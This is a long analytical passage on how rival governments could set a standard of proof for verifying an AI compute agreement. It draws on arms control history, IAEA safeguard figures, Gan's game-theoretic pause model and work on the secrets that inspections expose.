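A joint experiment can show two governments how accurate a reading is, but they still have to decide whether it is accurate enough. That requires a standard of proof, which specifies how large a violation monitoring must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon, for a party to call an agreement verifiable. Daley asks the same questions about a compute threshold and expects politicians to answer them, within the limits of the instruments. If the best available methods would catch a secret training run 60 percent of the time, a government can't get 95 percent. But one government may accept 60 percent while another refuses 95. In a 1985 book for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, the physicist Allan Krass concluded that there is no general answer to how much verification is enough, so negotiators have to find one for each agreement.

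### From "adequate" to "effective"

During the SALT negotiations of the 1970s, American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting any militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, describes such violations as those that might undermine a party's security. The standard therefore tolerated some undetected cheating, because ten more Soviet warheads would have added little danger for a country that already faced several thousand.

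Officials in the Reagan administration thought this was too lenient. They believed that Moscow might break parts of a treaty even when it gained no military advantage, and that Washington would suffer politically if it seemed to tolerate this. Under their new standard of "effective" verification, the United States also had to be able to detect smaller violations, so that it could at least respond politically.

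The two standards give different verdicts on a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a very large one under construction deep in Siberia. By the older standard, monitoring had worked, because Washington knew about the radar years before it could operate. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, a 1980s paper from a conservative think tank, treats the radar as a failure because the treaty had not deterred the violation and Americans were still arguing about what to do. Moscow admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty, though that did not settle how much it mattered militarily.

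Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviets for several presidents, gave the best-known definition of effective verification to the Senate in 1988. Verification was effective, he said, if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* describes President Reagan's aim in almost the same words. Both versions are close to the "adequate" standard that the administration had rejected, and Woolf observes that the "effective" and "adequate" standards were quite similar in practice, particularly when officials were defending a treaty before the Senate.

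Nitze was defending the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. He conceded to the senators that the Soviets might hide a few, because "no verification regime could provide" assurance that they had not, according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. But he argued that a secret force large enough to matter would be expensive and risky to keep, and would become less reliable every year because the Soviets could not test-fire the missiles without giving themselves away.

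That argument doesn't apply well to AI. The owner of a secret model can test it in private as often as they like, and its weights don't decay. A hidden missile became less useful to a Soviet general over time, whereas a government can use a hidden model to develop a better one.

### How opponents and supporters moved the bar

An American president needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a treaty, so 34 opponents can always block one. Under the U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* section, the Secretary of State must report to Congress on how verifiable an arms control agreement is. A formal assessment must also accompany each treaty sent to the Senate, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), and the intelligence agencies will probably provide their own. An honest assessment lists what monitoring could miss, and opponents can quote that list when they argue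 against the treaty.

In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher (1990) found that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want an accord and think workable verification won't require them to give up too much. Players who don't want an accord make the real difficulties worse. Her history runs to the Reagan administration, which announced that a complete test ban was not an American priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified, so better seismographs would not have changed its position.

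Daley uses Gallagher's work to describe the dispute over muffling nuclear tests in underground cavities. Opponents of a test ban made the assumptions about rock, digging and concealment that most favoured a cheat. Supporters stressed how difficult the scheme would be and what would happen to a country that failed. Both sides had some scientific support, but neither side's standard followed from the science. Supporters could also lower their standard when they wanted a treaty, as Washington did in 1963 when it reduced its demand to seven inspections a year. SIPRI's *Verification* mocks exaggeration on both sides, by enthusiasts who claimed that satellites could read car number plates from 200 kilometres up and by opponents who invented "bizarre evasion scenarios".

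In *The politics of verification*, Van Der Vink and Paine (1993) are harsher about the talks of 1982 to 1990 on the 150-kiloton limit. They argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainty in American monitoring and then called it a fatal flaw, when the real obstacle was that several administrations wanted to keep developing warheads that needed testing. They plainly favoured a ban, but the Reagan announcement supports their argument. That doesn't mean every doubt was a tactic. The Foreign Service Journal makes a serious case for a strict standard: a country that wrongly believes a treaty has removed a threat is less likely to prepare for it, and if violations are hard to detect, the treaty may tempt the other side to cheat.

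Political timing also mattered. During the INF debate, the Senate demanded the entire negotiating record, which, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012), probably no senator ever reviewed. The delay ended when Reagan was about to meet Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow in May 1988, and the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, although the monitoring had not improved in the meantime.

Fourteen years later, Washington hardly asked for verification. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited each side's deployed strategic warheads but had no verification provisions and didn't define which warheads counted. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading the treaty. American officials had become less suspicious of Russia since 1988, while their satellites were at least as good. According to the Stimson Center, whether people think a treaty is verifiable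 depends on what they assume about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and their own ability to respond.

Washington's view of Beijing in 2026 is much closer to its view of Moscow in 1983 than in 2002, so an AI agreement would probably face the stricter standard. A president could avoid the Senate vote by signing an executive agreement instead of a treaty, though Congress might still expect the Secretary of State's report. China's standard is harder to determine because the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which approves important treaties, rarely argues with the leadership in public. American negotiators may not learn what Beijing considers sufficient until it rejects a proposal.

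Daley suggests making it harder to change the standard of proof later. Before testing any verification method, the parties would agree on which kinds of cheating it must withstand. They would then disclose who paid for the tests, have others repeat them, and publish the margins of error. A critic could still raise a new evasion scheme afterwards, but would need tested evidence to justify demanding more access. This seems worth doing, although it assumes both governments would trust the people running the tests.

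### The numbers behind nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It aims for timely detection if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of declared material to a weapon or an unknown purpose. To plan inspections, the agency had to put figures on this standard, which it publishes in its safeguards glossary.

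A significant quantity is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium, compared with about 6 in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. For uranium, it is 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 if the material is highly enriched, and 75 kilograms if it is low-enriched and needs further processing.

The time goals depend on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. That takes about 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium. The agency aims to detect a diversion within one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is a compromise, since a country with plutonium metal could finish the parts in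 a third of that time. Weekly inspections would have been frequent enough to match that pace, but they would have cost the agency and the plants much more.

Inspectors also need a target detection probability and a limit on false alarms. The agency has generally planned for a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity of the most sensitive material, and has accepted 50 or even 20 percent where the material is less sensitive or other safeguards help. It usually limits the chance of a false alarm, in which its statistics indicate a loss when nothing is missing, to 5 percent or less.

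A government can't choose all these figures freely. If the measurements have a standard error of σ (the typical size of a random error), the smallest loss that a single test can detect with 95 percent probability and a 5 percent false-alarm rate is about

(1.64 + 1.64) × σ, or 3.3σ.

The first 1.64 keeps false alarms down to 5 percent, and the second keeps missed losses down to 5 percent. A plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent has a σ of 80 kilograms. Over a full year, the smallest loss the agency can reliably detect from its accounts is about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. The agency can balance the books more often, and it uses cameras and seals to make up some of the difference, but it can't reliably detect an 8-kilogram loss from those yearly accounts.

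These goals also applied only to material that a country had declared. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the original system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. Iraq came close to building a weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. The strongest versions of nuclear verification have had no known major failures since, but Baker counts only a few known attempts at serious cheating, so these versions have rarely been tested.

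### Building the same standard for AI

The natural equivalent of a significant quantity is one forbidden training run, which was 10²⁶ operations in the earlier examples. Suppose a country declares 800,000 chips like those in Texas. Running at 40 percent of peak, they can do about 10²⁸ operations a year. If inspectors can account for that total with a standard error of 1 percent, the error is 10²⁶ operations, or one forbidden run. With the same 95 and 5 percent rates, the smallest amount of hidden work they could reliably detect would be 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than three forbidden runs.

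The two governments could instead keep separate accounts for each of a hundred sites. A forbidden run at any one site would then stand out, although an operator might spread it across all of them. But if inspectors tested every site monthly with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, they would get about 60 false alarms a year. To reduce that to one a year, they would have to raise the alarm threshold, which would increase the smallest amount of hidden work they could reliably detect at each site from 3.3 to 4.8 times the standard error. Two governments that distrust each other might well prefer to miss a little more hidden work if it meant fewer disputes over false alarms.

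The time goal has to come from the length of a secret run. Rearranging the earlier formula for a run's size gives

time = operations ÷ (chips × speed × utilisation),

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed achieved. Barnett puts the number of chips needed to train a leading model at 10,000 or 100,000. A hidden site would probably run a little less efficiently than an open one, so assume 35 percent utilisation and a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Ten thousand chips then do 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and need about 331 days for 10²⁶ operations, while 100,000 chips need about 33.

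| Chips | Power | Length of run today | After a year of threefold progress | After a year of sixtyfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 331 days | 110 days | 5.5 days |
| 30,000 | 42 megawatts | 110 days | 37 days | 1.8 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 33 days | 11 days | 13 hours |

The last two columns apply Barnett's range for algorithmic progress to the capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today. The sixtyfold figure is again probably too high.

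A country cheating at a secret site has to choose between speed and concealment. A 140-megawatt site could finish the prohibited work in a month, but satellites would almost certainly find it. A 14-megawatt site is close to the size that satellites start to miss, but it would need most of a year, which gives the other side that long to notice something. The worst case for inspectors is a large cluster that everyone knows about but wrongly believes to be doing permitted work.

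By Nitze's standard, detection has to come well before the training run ends. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Closing the data centre after training therefore no longer denies the violator the benefit.

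Suppose that inspectors visit each site every 30 days and always recognise a forbidden run when they see one, and that the two governments then need three weeks to check the finding, hear an explanation and decide what to do. To stop a 33-day run, inspectors have to arrive within its first 12 days. If the run is equally likely to start on any day between visits, the chance of that is 12 in 30, or 40 percent. An operator who knows the schedule can start the day after a visit, which leaves the other side about four days between discovery and completion. If the run takes 331 days, the same timing leaves about ten months.

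Unannounced visits would remove the advantage of knowing the schedule. If they happen at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance of at least one in the useful 12 days is 1 − e^(−12/30), or 33 percent. Few senators would accept that as proof, but it may be enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

### How much detection deters cheating

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how likely detection has to be before a country does better by complying. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, imagines two rivals that both pause work on more capable AI but continue safety research. The follower is six months behind. If the leader stood still, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader's work, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. So if the follower secretly keeps working on more capable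 AI during the pause, the leader has 12 months to find out and restart. This is the leader's response window, the time between the start of a violation and the point at which responding no longer helps. The 12-month window applies to a whole research programme rather than one training run.

In a model where each country either pauses or races to develop AI, each values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. Each expects half of that control if both pause or both race. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

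| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (*C*) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and succeeds (*T*) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (*R*) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances (*S*) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These values are illustrative assumptions, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the figures for survival and control. The argument depends mostly on the order of the values. Each country would prefer a joint pause to a race, but would do best by cheating successfully.

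If the leader discovers a secret advance in time, it resumes racing, since racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the probability of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, while complying is worth 2.5. The two are equal when *p* is 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent, and complying is the better choice at any higher probability.

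Gan turns this into a rate of monitoring. Suppose that monitoring of a cheating country would produce *m* findings a month on average, at random times, where a finding is public and truthful proof of the violation. The chance of no finding in a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Deterrence then requires

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

Here *ξ* measures how tempting it is to cheat, and the values in the table give ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. For a 12-month window, *m* has to be at least 0.032. At that minimum, a secret programme would go undiscovered for 31 months on average.

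There is also a most that the countries will pay. If monitoring costs each of them *η* for every unit of *m*, neither will spend more than it gains by pausing together instead of racing. The ceiling is therefore

*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*)/*η*.

Gan sets *η* at 27, so the ceiling is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible at the start because 0.032 is less than 0.056. However, *η* covers only resources such as staff and equipment. Gan leaves out the harm to security from letting a rival see more, and including it would presumably lower the ceiling.

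A government that wanted a 95 percent chance of detection within the same 12 months would need ln(20) ÷ 12, or about 0.25 findings a month. That is four and a half times the ceiling, the most monitoring these two countries would pay for, which gives about a 49 percent chance. In this example, an opponent could prevent an agreement that would have worked by persuading the Senate to insist on 50 percent, which sounds reasonable. Supporters would have to defend a standard under which 68 percent of secret advances would succeed by arguing that a sensible rival wouldn't attempt one.

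That defence depends on knowing what the rival wants. A government that knew its rival's payoffs could work out that cheating wasn't worthwhile for the rival, and be reassured. A less certain government has to learn from the monitoring results. Suppose it needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival is complying, as in the earlier example of mutual restraint, and starts at 60 percent. If monitoring would have detected cheating 32 percent of the time, a year without a finding raises its estimate only to 69 percent. To reach 80 percent, it needs monitoring that would have detected cheating about 63 percent of the time, which is more than the two countries in Gan's example would pay for. Reassuring a government can therefore require considerably more detection than deterring its rival does.

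Gan also assumes no false alarms. Suppose monitoring produces one convincing false finding every five years on average. Over the 36-month pause in his example, the chance of at least one is 45 percent. If the accuser restarted its programme each time, nearly half of such agreements would collapse even though both sides had complied. The governments could wait for a second finding before acting, but waiting would use up part of the response window.

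### Why the standard has to tighten

Even if both countries comply, the response window shrinks during the pause. Gan assumes that AI development stops but chip purchases don't, and that each country's compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later has more chips, so it makes the same progress in less time.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Findings a month needed for deterrence |
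|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.0667 |

The ceiling on monitoring stays at 0.0556 throughout the pause. The monitoring needed to deter cheating exceeds this ceiling once the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but its burden would outweigh the value of the pause to either country. The leader is still as far ahead as on the first day, so comparing the two countries' best models would give no warning of this change.

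The last workable date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries do equal safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. If the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8. If governments spend two months arguing over what a finding means, it falls to month 10.9, a loss of eight months.

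Rivals that are closer together have less time. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at Gan's baseline cost, though one could at half that cost. Washington and Beijing would therefore need some shared view of the gap between them before they could agree on how much monitoring they need, but each has reasons to misstate its own position.

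The model also depends on what counts as benefiting from a violation. Gan treats the follower as having gained a decisive advantage once it passes the paused leader. But in his simulation, even if the follower cheats from the first day and meets no response, the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. Such a violation would not be worth deterring if only the final result mattered, but it would be if the follower could use a temporary lead for, say, a crippling cyberattack.

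Gan's catastrophe figures are also much milder than those in the scenario he draws on, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause carries 2.3 percent. With those figures, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race. Its rival would know this, so at first no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk of racing falls enough to make the leader's threat to resume believable, and the agreement can work from month 6.1 to month 10.4. For people who want a pause because they think a race would be fatal, that same belief makes their threat to resume racing less convincing.

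Gan's dates are only as reliable as the payoffs he invented, but the window for detection will shrink as long as compute keeps growing and more compute speeds up research. A fixed deadline for detection would therefore become useless partway through an agreement. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, so detecting a secret advance within ten months would be soon enough. A year later the follower needs only 8.6 months, and inspectors who met the same deadline could report the violation after the follower had overtaken the leader. Negotiators could shorten the deadline on a fixed schedule, or they could limit new chips as well as training so that the window shrinks more slowly.

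## Why showing more can be dangerous

Meeting a shorter deadline usually requires more frequent visits, closer instruments or fuller records. These give a rival collateral information, meaning anything it learns beyond whether the other side is complying. An inspector counting missiles may also learn how many soldiers guard them and which way the radar points.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that countries refuse to let rivals inspect their weapons because doing so can be dangerous, and they think this is the main reason rivals so rarely agree to limit those weapons. An arms race wastes money that both sides could keep if they settled on the outcome in advance. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why they race anyway, because a country can remove that fear by letting its rival look anywhere at any time.

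### How much access is too much

Suppose country B could arm in secret and country A wants to check that it doesn't. A needs enough access to make B expect that cheating would fail. B needs to be sure that A won't learn enough to gain more from attacking or outbuilding B than from keeping the deal. A deal that depends on access is possible only if the least access that would satisfy A is no more than the most that B can safely allow.

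A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how access can destroy a deal. The two countries are in dispute over something worth 100. An arms race would leave A with 50 and B with 30 and waste the other 20, which a deal would save. But B could also shut out the inspectors and arm openly. Suppose that costs 2 and has a one-in-five chance of success, and that success is worth 70 to B and failure 30. The option is then worth

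0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 30 − 2 = 36.

A deal has to give B at least 36, which leaves at most 64 for A. Before inspections, A expects to get 50 from a conflict. If what A learns from inspections raises that to 60, a deal can still satisfy both countries, but if it raises it to 70, no division of the 100 will. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two countries that both arm, and the main results hold.

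If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. B could let A inspect everything, A would see any cheating at once, and neither country would be weaker than in an arms race. Coe and Vaynman treat the cost of inspectors and equipment as negligible, while Gan's model includes no other cost. A real AI agreement would involve both that cost and the danger of exposure.

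### Saddam's palaces and Britain's bare cupboard

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to check that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing visits, and American officials took this as a sign that it had something to hide. Most of the obstruction was at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, Iraqi officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

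Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because a factory that made airliners could soon switch to bombers. Britain resisted inspection because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, not because it had secret weapons to hide. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspection would also have shown France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, how little that guarantee was worth.

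Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced SALT I in 1972, after satellites had become good enough to count launchers without inspectors.

The arms races in these cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and fear of exposure didn't necessarily cause all of that spending. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, thinks the espionage problem matters but would first ask why adversaries would negotiate at all. Gallagher's history of nuclear testing puts more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home can block agreements only because monitoring strict enough to satisfy them is usually too dangerous to accept. This explanation fits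 Britain in 1932 better than it fits the Reagan administration, which didn't want a complete test ban, even a verifiable one.

The problem eases when rivals can monitor each other from outside, when few other secrets are kept near the restricted activity, and when both societies are open enough that inspectors learn little new. A trusted third party could also inspect everything and report only whether a country was complying. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found in *Who Watches* that international bodies carry out a disproportionate share of inspections between adversaries, which suggests that their credibility matters. Their record of protecting secrets is mixed, since the CIA infiltrated inspection teams in Iraq, but Baker quotes a statement that the International Atomic Energy Agency had no substantiated case of a leak after decades of handling confidential information.

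### Two properties of a technology

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, later studied why some technologies are harder to limit than others. They looked at how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into civilian industry and the rest of the armed forces. Inspectors need more access to confirm compliance when the uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is deeply integrated, the same access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

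Daley illustrates this with missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain valuable processes unrelated to any of them. The worst case is a technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and which is deeply integrated with other activities, because inspectors are then likely to need more access than the host can allow.

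### Missiles at the factory gate

The first round of INF talks, from 1980 to 1983, failed partly over access. Mobile missiles could move at night and escape satellites, so the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of missile-related sites. The Soviets refused. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing in the United States, and decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either.

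In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, Washington asked for intrusive inspection at only one production plant. Under the final treaty, American inspectors lived beside the missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna, Utah. They checked what came out of the gate but couldn't go inside. The Votkinsk plant assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that resembled the banned SS-20, so American engineers devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

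Inspectors had the same difficulty at missile bases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes equipment that identified missile types by the neutrons they gave off. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so their neutron patterns differed and inspectors did not have to open the canisters. According to *The GPT Dilemma* (2024), inspectors could also count missiles, read serial numbers and watch the destruction of banned missiles.

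Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less dangerous, because they believed their generals opposed them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Exposing these would embarrass the army without weakening it. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that lower risk made the deal possible. Gorbachev may also have been ready to discount the risk because he wanted an agreement. Both explanations are probably true, since the narrower inspections gave him fewer objections to overrule. The treaty's ban on the whole class of missile also helped, because a single SS-20 found after the deadline would have proved a violation.

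### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons are a harder case because much of the equipment and many of the ingredients are also used in ordinary industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, still lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" at any site in another member's territory. The host can't refuse, but it can limit what inspectors see, a practice called managed access, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to address the suspicion another way.

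The convention allows the host to remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The host can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. It can restrict chemical tests to the presence or absence of listed substances, so that a company needn't reveal what else it makes. Such narrow tests can be enough even in an industry full of secrets, because a nerve agent and its breakdown products can be distinguished from a pesticide, even in a plant that could make either.

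Inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to commercial chemical plants under the convention, which is good evidence that industry can accept such rules. The evidence on challenge inspections is much weaker, because no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The United States also weakened inspection rights with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and forbids inspectors to send samples to foreign laboratories.

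*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats these inspections as a useful precedent for checking AI hardware, but the rules would need rewriting. They let the host log off its computers, which an AI inspector would need to examine. They also let it keep inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Traces of a nerve agent may well survive that delay, but an AI operator could use the time to stop a run, copy the weights to a few drives and load innocent software.

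### The biological protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. Members negotiated a protocol from 1995 to 2001 that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed.

Washington's two main objections were that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats and that it would endanger American biodefence work and companies' confidential information. Coe and Vaynman's argument predicts that the same inspections can be both too weak and too intrusive. A country can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample in ordinary equipment and then clean the equipment. A laboratory that develops vaccines may keep the same microbe for good reasons, so finding it is weak evidence of cheating. Inspectors would have had to examine what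 the work was for, which would have exposed research that companies and armies wanted to protect.

However, the failure had several other causes. Some developing countries wanted Western governments to end their export controls on biological equipment, and those governments refused. The United States had secret biodefence projects, some of which came close to what the convention prohibits, and the new Bush administration was generally sceptical of multilateral treaties. Negotiators had also weakened the text over six years to meet objections, which left supporters with less to defend. European governments with large drug industries were still willing to continue, so the danger of exposure, though a serious obstacle, can't have been decisive by itself. Daley similarly concludes that ordinary politics helped to defeat the protocol and that the nature of biotechnology made those politics harder.

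### What AI records would give away

A large data centre is relatively easy to monitor from outside because it stays in one place and needs a lot of power. Its use is harder to determine, since the same chips may serve a chatbot, a drug company and an intelligence agency in one afternoon. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas computations leave no physical traces on a chip. Inspectors therefore depend heavily on records, which contain far more than they need to answer any one question.

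A training record could reveal a lot. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer might record to support claims about a model: the data and how it was sampled, the code, the software versions, the training settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The table shows what a rival could learn from such a record and from simpler kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Military work | Commercial methods | National capacity |
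|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Which sites serve the armed forces or intelligence agencies | How many chips each company has, and of what type | How much computing the country could mobilise in a crisis, and how far it relies on foreign chips |
| Usage records | When secret jobs displace ordinary ones, perhaps before an operation | How often a company runs large experiments, and how efficiently | Spare capacity, breakdowns and bottlenecks |
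| Training logs | Data from particular sensors, languages or places | The mixture of data, the code and the settings behind a model | Whether domestic chips and software work well at large scale |

Hashes would hide some of this, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes them for the settings and the type of chip. But a hash is easy to guess when there are few possible values. If a country uses only six types of chip, a rival can hash all six names and see which one matches, unless the operator mixes in a secret random number first. The start and end times would still show how long the company's experiments take.

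An operator can reveal a sensitive figure by declaring two that look harmless. Suppose the operator in Texas declares that its 70,000 chips trained for sixty days and performed 1.45 × 10²⁶ operations. Their theoretical maximum was 3.63 × 10²⁶, so anyone can work out that the company achieves 40 percent of peak. A Chinese competitor at 25 percent would learn how much room it had to improve. Inspectors need that percentage to decide how many unexplained chip-hours are too many.

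A chip count poses a particular danger for Beijing because a full Chinese inventory with serial numbers would help Washington find out which American chips had evaded its export controls and who had sold them. American officials already investigate such sales, as they did with Megaspeed. Beijing would be giving inspectors information that helped its rival's campaign against it. Saddam made the same complaint, though his life was at much greater risk.

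Testing the finished model can avoid exposing how a company trained it, but the test result may itself be secret. *The GPT Dilemma* gives the example of a model that can detect the movements of mobile nuclear launchers. A government with such a model would be very unlikely to let a rival test it for that ability. A 2026 Uppsala University analysis of past arms control agreements predicts that oversight of advanced AI will remain selective, because deep access to systems and training data is much harder to justify. It adds that strong political pressure can change this, as it did for the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over each other's territory.

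An agreement can protect military work by exempting some sites from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but, on Coe and Vaynman's account, not of the military bases where Iran reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have shown the United States what to bomb. An AI agreement could similarly exempt a few military data centres but cap each at 5,000 chips. Inspectors would count chips at the gate, as they counted missiles at Votkinsk, and never go in. At 40 percent of peak performance, 5,000 chips like those in Texas would take about 19 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. The cap, like a compute threshold, would have to fall as algorithms improved. Each government would also have to accept not knowing what the other's exempt chips were doing.

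### Does secrecy have to breed more demands?

Daley argues that in AI these problems make each other worse. A country that fears what its rival might infer hands over less data. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents in the other country use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the first country more afraid. AI speeds up this cycle, because software that can spot a forbidden training run in a year of power readings can also pick out the schedule of permitted but secret ones. The host also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same data with better software in ten years. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system can sometimes leave less room for agreement.

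This cycle can escalate or die out. Suppose each demand for access makes the host withhold something, which leads to another demand. If each demand is half as large as the last, the total is only twice the first demand. If each is 20 percent larger than the last, the demands keep growing. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for AI.

Some arms control talks have overcome this problem and others have not. In the INF talks, fear of exposure led Washington to ask for less access, and the two sides settled on less than either had expected. Better satellites made SALT possible because they improved detection without requiring either side to admit inspectors. The biological weapons talks look more like Daley's cycle, since every concession to secrecy made it easier to call the protocol useless.

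A fixed standard of proof could break the cycle. If the standard is the least monitoring that makes cheating not worth the risk, the amount required doesn't change when opponents point to the remaining doubt. But if the response window shrinks during a pause, as it does in Gan's model, governments will have honest reasons to keep asking for more access, and the host couldn't easily tell these requests from attempts to spy. Daley thinks good design could slow the cycle but not stop it entirely.

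### Measuring what leaks

He recommends a design with a property he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure, which means revealing only what a check requires. That work measured leakage and reduced it in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he doesn't describe the tasks or the measure of leakage. He warns that success in these tasks doesn't show that a whole monitoring system could keep secrets from a hostile state.

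The simplest measure of leakage is the amount of information that leaves a site. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. If a hundred sites each gave one such answer a month, a rival would receive at most 1,200 bits a year, whereas a single power meter that takes two readings a second produces 63 million readings a year. But yes-or-no answers can still reveal a lot if the inspector chooses the questions. An inspector who can ask whether a site's total is above any chosen figure needs only ten questions to narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range. An agreement would therefore have to fix the question as well as the form of the answer.

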